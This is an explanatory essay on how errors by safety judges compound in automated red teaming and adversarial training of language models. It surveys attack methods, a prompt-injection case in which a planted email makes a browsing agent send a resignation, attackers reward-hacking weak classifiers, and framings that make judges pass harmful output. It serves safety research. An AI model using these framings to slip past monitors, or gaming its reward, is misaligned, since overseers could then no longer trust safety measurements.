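# How grader errors compound in automated red teaming and adversarial training

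## What is chained together, and where can a wrong grade enter?

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before a hostile person does. With large language models, this mostly means writing prompts that draw out answers the developer does not want, such as working instructions for a crime or somebody's private data. People did this by hand at first, and many still do. But human red teamers are slow and expensive, and the model they attack keeps changing, so since about 2022 developers have increasingly used other models to do the work.

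Automated red teaming has three parts. An *attacker* model writes prompts intended to make a *target model* (some papers say "defender") misbehave. The target answers them, and a *judge* decides whether each answer is harmful. The judge, which papers also call a grader, verifier or safety classifier, may be a large language model, a small classifier or an ordinary program. In *adversarial training*, developers then train the target on attacks that currently succeed against it. Nobody reads most of the answers, so almost every step treats the judge's verdicts as correct, and a wrong verdict affects the steps that follow.

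### One attack from prompt to test

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop at Microsoft that has all the parts. The attacker receives a harmful objective and instructions about strategy, then writes a prompt. The target replies. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compares the reply with the objective and gives a score $\mathcal{A}$ between 0 and 1. A reply scores much above zero only if it is on topic and either harmful or detailed. In the multi-turn version, the attacker sees the reply and tries again until it runs out of turns or a score passes 0.9.

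The researchers then use the score to train both models in turn. For some number of steps they hold the target fixed and update the attacker, whose main reward is $\mathcal{A}$. Then they freeze the attacker and update the target, whose reward is $1-\mathcal{A}$. They mix harmless requests into the target's training and reward helpful answers to those, because otherwise the target could earn a high reward by refusing everything. Finally, they run both models on benchmark prompts and report an *attack success rate*, the share of attacked requests that drew out harmful output. For this evaluation they use other judges, a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark for the attackers and each benchmark's recommended classifier for the targets.

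In one loop, a judge can select which attacks go into the training data, reward the attacker, reward the target, and score the final test. One model often does several of these four jobs, but a mistake has a different effect in each. A wrong selection puts a failed attack into the training data or leaves a working one out. A wrong reward for the attacker teaches it to write more prompts of a kind that did not work. A wrong reward for the target can reinforce a harmful answer or discourage a good one. A wrong grade in the final test changes what the developer believes about the model, and so perhaps whether the model ships, without changing any model.

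### Four verdicts, and a trap in their names

Identifying a judge's errors requires a *reference label*, a verdict treated as true, which is usually a careful human label. Comparing the judge's verdict with this label gives four cases, and how each case affects the rewards depends on which model is being trained.

| The output is | The judge calls it | Name | Safety papers' term | Attacker's reward | Target's reward |
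|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| harmful | harmful | caught harm | true positive | deserved | rightly withheld |
| harmful | safe | missed harm | false negative | wrongly withheld | undeserved |
| harmless | harmful | false alarm | false positive | undeserved | wrongly withheld |
| harmless | safe | correct pass | true negative | rightly withheld | deserved |

Even judges that are simple programs make both kinds of error. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, tested their attacker partly with detectors from garak, an open-source tool for probing language models. The detectors rely on text patterns and similar rules. They can record a successful attack as a failure (a missed harm) when the rules don't cover the form it takes. They can also record a refusal as a successful attack (a false alarm) when nobody foresaw the target's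 wording.

Safety papers usually treat "harmful" as the positive class, because harm is what the classifier is meant to detect, while papers on training models to do mathematics treat "correct" as positive. If a judge passes a harmful answer while the target is in training, the error is therefore a false negative in safety terms. The answer has also received an *undeserved reward*, meaning a reward for an output that failed the real aim, which the mathematics papers call a false positive. Much of the controlled evidence about wrong rewards comes from mathematics and coding, where researchers can check an answer exactly. Anyone applying those findings to safety has to swap the labels, so that a result about false positives in mathematics training bears on a safety judge's false negatives.

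The swap applies only to the target. An attacker earns its reward when the judge's verdict is "harmful", so its undeserved rewards are false positives in both vocabularies. For example, *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) replaced the judge that rewarded its attacker with a weaker hate-speech classifier. The attacker then began to produce what the paper calls "false positive prompts", which the classifier rewarded even though they drew out no real harm. The paper describes this as *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure.

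### How a score becomes an update

Many recent systems turn scores into training with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. (The *policy* is simply the model in training, whether attacker or target.) *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the method to DeepSeekMath, a project on mathematical reasoning. Older methods train a second model, the critic, to estimate how good an answer ought to be. GRPO does without one, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains, and takes its baseline from a group of answers to the same prompt. The policy writes $G$ answers, the judge gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each answer gets an *advantage*:

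$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G) + \epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It also limits how far a single update can move the model and penalizes the model for drifting from where it started.

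A small made-up case shows what a wrong grade does here. A target writes four answers to one attack, and all four are harmful. An accurate judge gives each a reward of 0. The advantages are all zero, and the group teaches nothing. Now let the judge miss one of the four, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The missed answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and the other three get about −0.58 each. One mistake has turned a silent group into a push toward a particular harmful answer. (If the judge misses all four, the rewards are equal again and the push disappears.)

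Even a small mistake can matter. The formula divides by the spread of the rewards, so rewards of 0.02, 0, 0, 0 give almost the same advantages as 1, 0, 0, 0. A judge that scores on a sliding scale and rates one harmful answer very slightly higher than the rest can affect training nearly as much as a judge that passes it outright. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), which trains AI agents this way, notes that this normalization within a task largely removes differences in reward scale between tasks, and adds a weight to restore some of what is lost.

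### From a fixed target to joint training

The judge had less to do in early systems. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) attacked a chatbot version of Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model, and used a smaller Gopher fine-tuned to spot offensive replies as the judge. They began with half a million questions from an attacker that had no special training, and 3.7% of these drew an offensive reply. They then used the judge's verdicts to pick out questions that had drawn offensive replies as examples for the attacker, and finally as a reward for reinforcement learning. In the strongest setting, the attacker drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, though 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible" (for example, asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible).

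The same classifier rewarded this attacker and counted its successes. Because the researchers did not retrain the chatbot, a wrong grade could distort only the list of failures. They thought false alarms were manageable, because people or other classifiers could recheck the flagged replies. They considered missed harms worse, presumably because nobody has a reason to recheck a reply that the classifier has passed.

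*MART* (Multi-round Automatic Red-Teaming; Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) trained both the attacker and the target over several rounds. A safety reward model scored every answer from the target. If the score fell below a threshold, the prompt counted as a successful attack and went into the attacker's next training set. If the answer scored high enough on safety, and also on a separate helpfulness model, it went into the target's training set. *MART* used selection and fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, but selecting the target's own answers has the same effect as rewarding them. The same safety model then scored the final test.

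Ge and colleagues saw the risk in that arrangement and had people label the test answers as well. On their own set of adversarial prompts, four rounds of MART cut the rate of unsafe answers from 31.4% to 4.8% according to the safety model, but from 17.2% to 8.0% according to people. The measured improvement was therefore 85% or 54%, depending on the grader. The gap may come largely from how the safety model grades safer models in general, rather than from the target learning to satisfy that particular grader. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had no part in the MART loop, yet the safety model also found about half as many unsafe answers from them as people did (2.9% against 5.7% for ChatGPT). On a second set of prompts, the safety model marked more of the MART target's answers unsafe than people did, 6.9% against 4.9%.

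Judges also became more specific. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) used a language model to generate thousands of attack goals, each with its own yes/no question for a grader, such as whether a text urges daily exercise. The attacker's reward was the grader's probability of "yes". For attacks meant to produce unsafe text, they averaged this with a score from OpenAI's general moderation classifier. They also trained a plain attacker using only the moderation score and a length penalty. It succeeded 96% of the time according to the moderation classifier, but never according to the goal-specific graders. Neither figure is an error rate, because the two judges measured different things and this attacker was not rewarded for meeting the specific goals. But an "attack success rate"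 reported without naming the judge could refer to either measure.

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly trained attacker and target together with reinforcement learning. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had a single model play both roles and trained it with RE++ instead of GRPO. Their judge, a classifier called WildGuard, gives each exchange three labels: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. The prompt label is another place where an error can enter. The target earns a reward for refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones, so if WildGuard mislabels a harmful prompt as harmless, the target is penalized for refusing it, even when both labels on the answer are right.

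Liu and colleagues also prove a safety guarantee, but it depends on how accurately a reward model scores answers. They treat training as a zero-sum game in which the target tries to raise the reward model's score and the attacker tries to lower it. A plain refusal scores zero. If the game reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its play, the target never scores below zero on any prompt, because it could always have refused. The theorem defines "safe" as a score of at least zero, so a harmful answer counts as safe if the reward model scores it above zero.

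GRPO versions followed in 2026. *MAGIC* (2026) and *DACE* (2026) both update the attacker and target in turn, as Bullwinkel and colleagues do, and *DACE* also replays attacks from an archive in later rounds. *AgentSafeEvo* computes both sides' advantages from the same interactions, and its attacker reward depends on the target's average reward, so a single wrong grade affects both models at once.

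The table shows what performed each role in the systems whose judges are easiest to compare. Some of these systems used a different judge for the final test.

| System | Selects attacks | Rewards the attacker | Rewards the target | Scores the final test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues | offensiveness classifier | same classifier | no retraining | same classifier |
| Ge and colleagues | safety reward model | same model, by selection | same model plus a helpfulness model, by selection | same safety model, with a human check |
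| Beutel and colleagues | no separate step | yes/no graders, plus a moderation classifier for unsafe text | no retraining | yes/no graders for injections, moderation classifier for unsafe text |
| Liu and colleagues | no separate step | WildGuard | WildGuard | WildGuard on some tests, other judges or fixed labels on others |
| Padmakumar and colleagues | no separate step | Qwen3-8B or the target itself | no retraining | a larger Qwen3 model, or garak detectors |
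| Bullwinkel and colleagues | no separate step | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 | HarmBench and other benchmark classifiers |

### The loop in a shipped product

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives the clearest public account of such a loop in a consumer product. Atlas was a web browser with an agent that could read pages, click and type on the user's behalf. This exposed the agent to *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or an email and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker plants an email in the user's inbox. When the user later asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email and sends the user's resignation to the CEO.

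OpenAI trained a language model with reinforcement learning to find attacks like this. The attacker can send a draft attack to a simulator, which simulates how the agent would react and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise and retest the draft several times before committing to an attack. OpenAI continuously trains new versions of the agent against its best attacker, prioritizing attacks that currently succeed. By December 2025, OpenAI had released one such version to all Atlas users.

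Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, reported that OpenAI planned to close the browser on 9 August 2026 and move the agent's browsing abilities into the ChatGPT desktop app. But OpenAI kept using the method, and in July 2026 it described GPT-Red, an internal attacker it used to adversarially train GPT-5.6 (The Hacker News, 2026). According to The Decoder, GPT-Red trains against target models that improve alongside it, and finds successful attacks in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers.

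The Atlas account describes the attacker in detail but includes very little about the judge. The judge must decide whether an attack succeeded, both to reward the attacker and to identify attacks that currently succeed against the agent. OpenAI does not say whether the judge is a language model, a program that checks whether the email was sent, or a person. It also reports no error rate for the judge and no attack success rate before or after the retraining. The attacker can learn more from the simulator's traces than from a pass or fail alone, but the traces do not determine what counts as a pass.

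This question is hard to answer for an agent because, as Beutel and colleagues point out, no general grader can tell whether a response followed an injected instruction. The same response may be right for one user's request and wrong for another's. They used the goal-specific yes/no grader instead, and they warn that an attacker can earn credit for finding a weakness in the grader rather than in the target. OpenAI may have used something similar for Atlas, but OpenAI doesn't say so in its account.

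## How often do safety judges err on the outputs that attacks produce?

The measured error rate depends heavily on which outputs people check. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their attackers with the HarmBench classifier, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned to recognize harmful answers. One audit against human labels found that this classifier misses about 3% of harmful outputs, and another found that it misses 44%. Neither audit is obviously wrong, because they checked different outputs and drew the boundary of harm in somewhat different places. Those two differences explain much of the conflict between published error rates. Nearly all the evidence comes from safety tasks, so little of it has to be extrapolated from mathematics or coding.

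### The largest audit mostly found false alarms

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected 6,642 human labels. They took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and put them to four open-weight target models, the smallest with 1 billion parameters and the largest with 32 billion. Some requests went in unaltered. The rest went through one of four attacks:

- GCG searches for a string of text to append to the request.
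- GCG-REINFORCE runs the same kind of search with a judge's score as its guide.
- PAIR has a second model rewrite the request.
- Best-of-N makes small random changes and tries again, up to 10,000 times.

People rated the outputs from 1 (a plain refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and anything from 3 upward counted as harmful.

The researchers then tested four judges on 2,746 of these outputs. Half were harmful for every pairing of model and attack, so guessing would score 50%. Average accuracy was only slightly above that (the paper gives both 53% and 57%). The HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to unaltered requests and 58% of Gemma-27B's. In general, larger models' outputs were slightly easier to judge. Accuracy also varied by topic. It averaged 70% on the 41 requests that the judges handled best, though some of that gain must come from selecting those requests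 after seeing the scores.

A judge can also do badly because its cutoff is badly placed. The area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, doesn't depend on the cutoff. It is the chance that the judge scores a random harmful output above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When JailJudge scored Llama-3.1-8B's outputs, its AUROC ranged from 0.48 under GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 under GCG. No cutoff makes a judge like that reliable, and averaging the four judges' scores didn't help much.

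These errors inflate attack success rates, especially for attacks that try many times. By the usual convention, an attack succeeds on a request if the judge flags any output. If a judge wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless outputs, independently each time, the chance of at least one flag in $N$ harmless outputs is $1-(1-f)^N$. With $f$ at 0.1% and 1,000 tries, that chance is 63%. Schwinn and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying each success rate by the judge's *precision*, the share of flagged outputs that people also call harmful. In the comparison they highlight, Best-of-N went from the most successful attack to the least successful.

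Overall precision was very probably low, with people confirming as harmful only about 22% of the outputs that reached them. The paper's printed figures contradict each other. It gives 1,437 harmful samples as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version repeats the total but gives no split. The counts are very probably right and the percentages swapped, because the paper also reports that samples become scarcer from rating 1 to rating 5. Ratings 1 and 2 must therefore hold at least two fifths of the samples, which rules out a harmless share of 22%.

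### The outputs that nobody labeled

Schwinn and colleagues first ran every output through another judge, the fine-tuned grader StrongREJECT, and sent people only the outputs that it scored as harmful. This filtering made sense because most attack attempts fail, and paying people to read thousands of refusals teaches very little. But the labels can't show how many harmful outputs StrongREJECT missed. Medical researchers call this problem *verification bias*. If only patients who test positive get the definitive examination, nobody learns how many sick patients tested negative.

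Take a made-up audit of 10,000 outputs. The judge flags 1,000, people read those, and they confirm 220. The judge's missed-harm rate now depends entirely on the 9,000 outputs that nobody read:

| Harmful share of the unread outputs | Harmful outputs missed | Missed-harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 4% |
| 1% | 90 | 29% |
| 10% | 900 | 80% |

The labels would look identical in all three cases.

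The same filter affects the results for the other four judges. The data exclude harmful outputs that StrongREJECT missed and easy refusals that it correctly marked harmless. StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged every harmless output that remains. "Near random chance" therefore describes the judges' performance on a hard subset, and they would probably be right far more often across everything the attacks produced. I think the finding still matters, because researchers count flagged outputs as successes and attackers are rewarded for them. But a target model is wrongly rewarded when a judge misses harm, and the largest audit provides very little evidence about those misses.

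It also limits the correction to attack success rates. Precision times the reported rate gives the share of outputs that are harmful *and* flagged. To get the share that are harmful, one has to add back what the judge missed:

$$\text{true rate} = \text{reported rate} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{missed-harm rate}}$$

Schwinn and colleagues could estimate the numerator but not the denominator.

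### Audits that checked both verdicts

Estimating how much harm a judge misses requires labeling some of the outputs it passed. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, did this for WildGuard, the classifier that supplied the rewards in Liu and colleagues' self-play training. They counted an attack as successful when WildGuard classified the response as not a refusal. Two authors labeled 400 responses that 150 small models gave to jailbreak prompts, without seeing WildGuard's verdicts. The researchers had sampled the responses from several groups, so they weighted each label by the size of its group.

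WildGuard classified 55% of responses as compliance, while people classified 30% that way. It missed only 2.3% of the responses that people counted as compliance, but it flagged more than a third of the others, and its precision was 0.53. If it behaved this way in Liu and colleagues' loop, the target would often lose reward for refusing a harmful prompt. It may well behave differently there, because Chang and colleagues studied models with only 1 billion parameters, whose refusals may be more muddled than those of larger models.

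On frontier models, a differently built judge erred in the opposite direction. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, tested safeguards against help with weapons and cyberattacks. Its judge used GPT-5.4-mini to score each response on compliance, relevance and harmful content, and flagged a response only if all three scores were high enough. Measured against 600 human labels, the judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless responses and missed 23.6% of harmful ones. It missed 33% in biology and 11% in cybersecurity, but those two figures are rough because each domain had only about 50 harmful responses. A judge like this would seldom deny a target model its reward for a safe answer, but it would often reward a harmful one.

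The true missed-harm rate could well be higher than 23.6%. For Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two models that attacks often broke, Timm and colleagues sampled roughly equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses. People found harm in 58 of the 206 unflagged ones. If the judge flags only a fifth of all responses from those models, and the unflagged ones are harmful at the rate found in the sample, it misses more than half of all harm. The researchers also relabeled the 84 responses on which person and judge had disagreed, which lowered the missed-harm rate from 28.5% to 23.6%. Because they didn't recheck the 516 agreements, the relabeling could remove apparent errors by the judge but not uncover new ones.

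A third audit, in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), deliberately focused on difficult cases. One annotator labeled 618 responses, mostly ones on which an automated grader had abstained or had given conflicting verdicts over five attempts. The grader missed 31% of the breaches that the annotator found. Where its five verdicts conflicted, its agreement with the annotator was no better than chance. Even among 80 responses on which all five verdicts matched, the annotator disagreed with the grader on about one in five.

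The simplest way to avoid verification bias is to label every response. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight evaluators on 2,080 responses from two Llama models, and the first author labeled all 1,040 from the GCG attack. Only 48 were harmful. The HarmBench classifier missed 21 of them and raised 6 false alarms. Llama Guard 3 missed 3 and raised 20 false alarms. OpenAI's moderation tool missed 35 and raised 45 false alarms, which made up most of its flags.

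### Small changes in the output, large changes in the error rate

In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) compared the HarmBench classifier with three small chat models prompted to act as judges. The 596 labeled outputs came from the validation set that HarmBench's makers built for their classifier, which missed 2.6% of the harmful outputs. The chat models missed 35%, 83% and 94%. Gao used a single, untuned prompt, which may explain some of the chat models' errors. Padmakumar and colleagues used a chat model of roughly this size, Qwen3-8B, to reward their attacker, but it is newer than the ones Gao tested and may well be better.

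For these chat models, correcting for precision alone moves the success rate in the wrong direction. The best of them had a precision of 0.81 and missed 35% of harmful outputs, so by the formula above the true success rate is about 1.25 times the reported one. Multiplying the reported rate by precision alone would lower it by about a fifth.

Gao then took harmful outputs that each judge had caught and added innocuous framing around them, leaving the harmful text unchanged. At least one kind of framing reversed the verdict on 57% to 100% of these outputs for the chat-model judges, and on 3.4% for the HarmBench classifier. The 100% figure comes from only 16 outputs because that judge had caught so few. Two people checked 80 of the outputs with reversed verdicts and found that all were still harmful. Although the HarmBench classifier resisted most framing, an attack that used its weights reversed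 21 of 30 verdicts.

A judge's error rate can change even when nobody is trying to fool it. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 labeled outputs in other styles while keeping their meaning. A human annotator gave almost exactly the same labels as before. But when the outputs were rewritten to read like stories, the HarmBench classifier missed 36% of the harmful ones, up from 12%, and another judge, ShieldGemma, missed 70%, up from 50%. Rewriting them as bullet points made little difference. Many jailbreaks ask for fiction or role-play, so the attack itself pushes the output toward a style in which these judges miss more harm.

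WildGuard had the best baseline in that test, missing 2% of harmful outputs, but it missed 100% when Eiras and colleagues surrounded the harmful text with long harmless answers. Chang and colleagues had found that the same judge flagged far too much. Tests with *Judge Reliability Harness*, a tool from RAND, gave similar results across four judges and four benchmarks. No judge was reliable on every benchmark, and changes in formatting, wording or length could cause failures.

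*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 ways of manipulating judges. Schwinn and colleagues cite it as evidence that attacks can make judges pass harmful outputs, but its benchmark consists of translation, summarization, coding, reasoning and factual knowledge tasks. The paper shows that text inside an answer can raise the answer's score. This probably also holds for safety judges, but the paper doesn't measure how often they miss harmful outputs.

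The HarmBench classifier appears in enough of these audits to compare it with itself:

| Audit | Outputs | Harm missed | False alarms among harmless outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao | 596 from HarmBench's own validation set | 3% | 16% |
| Eiras and colleagues | 100 from a public set of labeled jailbreaks | 12% | 22% |
| Eiras and colleagues | the same 100, rewritten as stories | 36% | 14% |
| Wan and colleagues | 1,040 from the GCG attack | 44% | 0.6% |

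Each of the last three rows is based on only about 50 harmful outputs, so any of those missed-harm rates could be off by ten points or more. Errors of that size are much too small to explain the spread between the rates.

### Is the judge wrong, or does it mean something else by "harm"?

Part of the spread comes from differences in how outputs are labeled. Of the 21 harmful outputs that the HarmBench classifier missed in Wan and colleagues' audit, 14 were Llama-3's answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news and fake reviews. The classifier counts an output as harmful if it is an unambiguous instance of the requested behavior, while the annotator counted answers to misinformation requests as harmful if they could plausibly cause harm. Reasonable people could apply either test. In one case, Llama-3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates. Llama Guard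 3 and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the story for violence, while the HarmBench classifier treated it as parody.

Other disagreements are plain mistakes. The moderation tool flagged 34 Llama-3 responses that the annotator considered harmless, and phrase matching identified 32 of these as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. The tool scores the response alone and seems to flag it because of its topic. It also has no category for misinformation, which accounts for 23 of its 35 misses. I would count the flagged refusals as errors by the tool and attribute the missed misinformation to a bad choice of judge.

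The measured success rate also depends on the cutoff. Wan and colleagues took one judge's ratings on a scale of 1 to 5 and counted an attack as successful from 3 upward, which gave a success rate of 4.6%. Counting only a 5, as some earlier work did, gave 1.3%. The choice of judge can reverse a comparison between models. By the human labels, attacks succeeded about equally often against Llama-2 and Llama-3 (4.2% and 5.0%). Llama-3 looked safer under the HarmBench classifier (4.4% and 1.9%), while Llama-2 looked safer under the moderation tool (3.5% and 7.7%).

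Few red-teaming papers develop their own definition of harm. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 and found that 5 did, while 23 gave no definition. Most of the others took theirs from earlier work or left it to the judge. The resulting disagreement between judges can be large. In *Escaping Alignment* (2026), two judges scored the same 12 million outputs from one small model. The HarmBench classifier labeled 0.3% of them unsafe, and the Granite judge labeled 4.4% unsafe. Without human labels, there is no way to tell how much of that gap is error.

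Human auditors don't share one definition either. Schwinn and colleagues counted an output as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would never work. Timm and colleagues required specific, usable guidance toward the attacker's original goal, so they labeled a harmful answer to a different question "not jailbroken". That rule is sensible for measuring whether an attack achieved its goal, but it would be a poor rule for training the target, because a judge that matched those labels perfectly would still reward the target for giving dangerous instructions that the attacker hadn't asked for.

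Some outputs have no clear answer under any definition. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two raters labeled 240 responses, deliberately chosen to favor cases on which judges disagreed. After discussion, the raters still classed 108 as ambiguous or partial. GPT-4o matched their labels on 78% of the 132 clear ones. So ambiguity is a large part of the problem on hard outputs, but the judge is still unreliable when ambiguous cases are excluded.

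Writing the intended definition into the judge's prompt may not be enough to make the judge apply it. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tried this with 13 judges in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* and found that the judges were generally unlikely to change their verdicts when the stated definition differed from the one they had learned.

### How a judge can agree with people 95% of the time

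Papers on automated attacks often report that their judge agrees with people on well over 90% of outputs. Even when these figures are accurate, they can be a poor measure of how often the judge misses harmful outputs.

One reason judges can have low error rates is that the outputs are easy to classify. A good judge usually classifies a response correctly when the answer is obvious to people. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports 96% agreement between GPT-4 and the majority of three annotators on 100 responses, about half of them harmful. The annotators' agreement with each other was 0.97 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. By comparison, the two annotators in Chang and colleagues' audit of jailbreak responses reached 0.77 on whether a response was a refusal, and Timm and colleagues'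 annotators reached 0.80.

Small samples also make measured error rates imprecise. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) validated GPT-4 as a judge on 100 outputs and found 92% agreement, with 13.2% of harmful outputs missed. Those percentages correspond to 5 misses among 38 harmful outputs, which is compatible with a true miss rate of about 6% to 27%. Even a judge that catches all 50 harmful outputs in a sample could, by the usual rule of thumb, miss 6% of harmful outputs in general.

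But the share of plain refusals probably matters most. In Wan and colleagues' sample, 992 of 1,040 responses were harmless, so a judge that labelled every response harmless would agree with the annotator 95% of the time and miss every harmful one. The HarmBench classifier reached 97% agreement but missed 44% of the harmful ones. Phrase matching, which looks for the wording of a refusal, also reached 97%. *JailbreakBench* (2024) tested the same approach on 200 jailbreak prompts and responses, and it agreed with people 56% of the time.

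Validating a judge on one target model does not establish its accuracy on another. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, compared two judges' verdicts with human judgments on outputs from five target models. The GPT judge's agreement with people was especially low on outputs from DeepSeek and Qwen3, while Llama Guard marked many harmless answers as unsafe.

The same set of labels can give very different accuracy figures depending on how the labels are weighted. Before their audit of jailbreak responses, Chang and colleagues had labeled 1,200 responses to a wider mix of prompts, and 40% of that sample consisted of cases on which WildGuard and a second judge disagreed. WildGuard's accuracy was 76% when all labels counted equally and 88% when they were weighted to match how common each kind of response was. The weighted figure was 84% on each of the two sources of jailbreak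 prompts and between 91% and 94% on the other five sources, which were mostly plain requests.

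## What happens to a missed harm as it passes down the chain?

A judge can catch nearly all harm of one kind and almost none of another. WildGuard, for example, failed on harm buried in long, otherwise harmless answers. Training against such a judge changes how much of each kind of harm the target produces, so the judge's average error rate before training is a poor guide to the harm that remains afterwards.

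### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a developer runs 10,000 attacks on a target model, and 1,000 of them produce harmful outputs. The harm is plain in 800 of these outputs, and the judge flags 95% of them. It is disguised in the other 200, perhaps as part of a story, and the judge flags only 10% of those. The judge also flags 2% of the 9,000 harmless outputs. In total it flags 960 outputs, of which 760 are plain harms, 20 are disguised harms and 180 are false alarms. The measured attack success rate is therefore 9.6%, while the true rate is 10%. The rates are close only because the false alarms offset most of the 220 harms the judge missed.

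The developer then trains the target on these verdicts. Assume training removes each kind of harm in proportion to how often the judge flags it, so it removes 95% of the plain harm but only 10% of the disguised harm. The middle column below shows the results when the developer repeats the 10,000 attacks. The last column shows the results if training instead removes half of the disguised harm, which could happen if the target learns to refuse more broadly than the judge's verdicts require.

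| | Before training | After, removal in proportion to flags | After, half of the disguised harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harm | 800 | 40 | 40 |
| Disguised harm | 200 | 180 | 100 |
| True success rate | 10% | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| Harmful outputs flagged | 780 | 56 | 48 |
| False alarms | 180 | 196 | 197 |
| Measured success rate | 9.6% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Share of harm detected | 78% | 25% | 34% |

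In the middle column, the measured rate looks sound, since it has dropped from 9.6% to 2.5% and the true rate has dropped by about as much. But disguised harm now makes up 180 of the 220 remaining harms (82%), so the judge detects only a quarter of all harm, down from more than three quarters. It still flags 95% of plain harm and 10% of disguised harm.

The measured rate is also almost the same in the last two columns, although one target produces over half as much harm again as the other. If $a$ is the share of outputs with plain harm and $b$ the share with disguised harm, then

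$$\text{measured rate} = 0.02 + 0.93\,a + 0.08\,b$$

The 0.02 is the false-alarm rate. Each coefficient is the difference between how often the judge flags that kind of harm and how often it flags a harmless output. After training, false alarms account for most of the measured rate, and disguised harm has little effect on it. If disguised harm grew from the middle column's 1.8% of outputs to 10%, the target would be slightly worse than before training, but the measured rate would rise only from 2.5% to 3.2%.

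### Why an unchanged judge detects less

A test's detection rate depends on the mix of cases it is used on, which medical researchers call the *spectrum effect*. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives the example of a pregnancy test that would look better in an antenatal clinic than in the wider community, where some women are in the very early stages of pregnancy. In medicine, the mix usually differs because the test has moved to another group of patients, whereas in adversarial training the judge's own verdicts change it. This is like a clinic curing everyone who tested positive and then running the same test on the people who are still sick.

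A detection rate measured before training therefore shouldn't be applied to the trained model. Correcting the 2.5% in the middle column with the old 78% would suggest that the harm rate had fallen to about 0.7%, a third of its true level.

A judge's detection rate can also differ between models that haven't been trained against it. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had one judge grade solutions to school mathematics problems from models of different sizes. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from a model with 14 billion. The larger model made fewer mistakes, but they were more convincing. The same may well hold for safety, although a harmful answer isn't necessarily as hard to spot as a subtle algebra error.

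### Which steps are assumptions

The table's remaining rows are calculated from the first two. The counts of plain and disguised harm after training are assumptions. The example also assumes that the judge's flag rate for each kind stays the same, although the target might learn to write disguised harm that is even harder to recognize. Finally, it reuses the same 10,000 attacks, whereas an attacker still in training would change them.

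Rajput and colleagues have a simple model of the first assumption. They split errors into a part $d_t$ that the judge detects in round $t$ and a part $b_t$ that it doesn't, and write

$$b_{t+1} = b_t - \gamma\,(d_t - d_{t+1}) + \alpha\, b_t$$

$\gamma$ measures how far corrections to detected errors carry over to undetected ones, and $\alpha$ measures how strongly training reinforces the undetected ones. If both are zero and training eventually removes all detected errors, the remaining errors are exactly those the judge missed at the start. In the worked example, that is 220 harms, the total in the middle column. A $\gamma$ of about 0.1 gives the 140 in the last column.

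Rajput and colleagues also simulated the process with a small classifier and a judge with a built-in blind spot. When they trained only on corrections to rejected answers, undetected errors fell from 33% of answers to 25%, so about a quarter of them disappeared without any direct signal. When they also trained on the answers the judge had accepted, undetected errors fell only to 30%. Reinforcement learning for a target is closer to the second setup because it also reinforces accepted answers. The simulation can show that both effects are possible, but their sizes don't transfer to language models.

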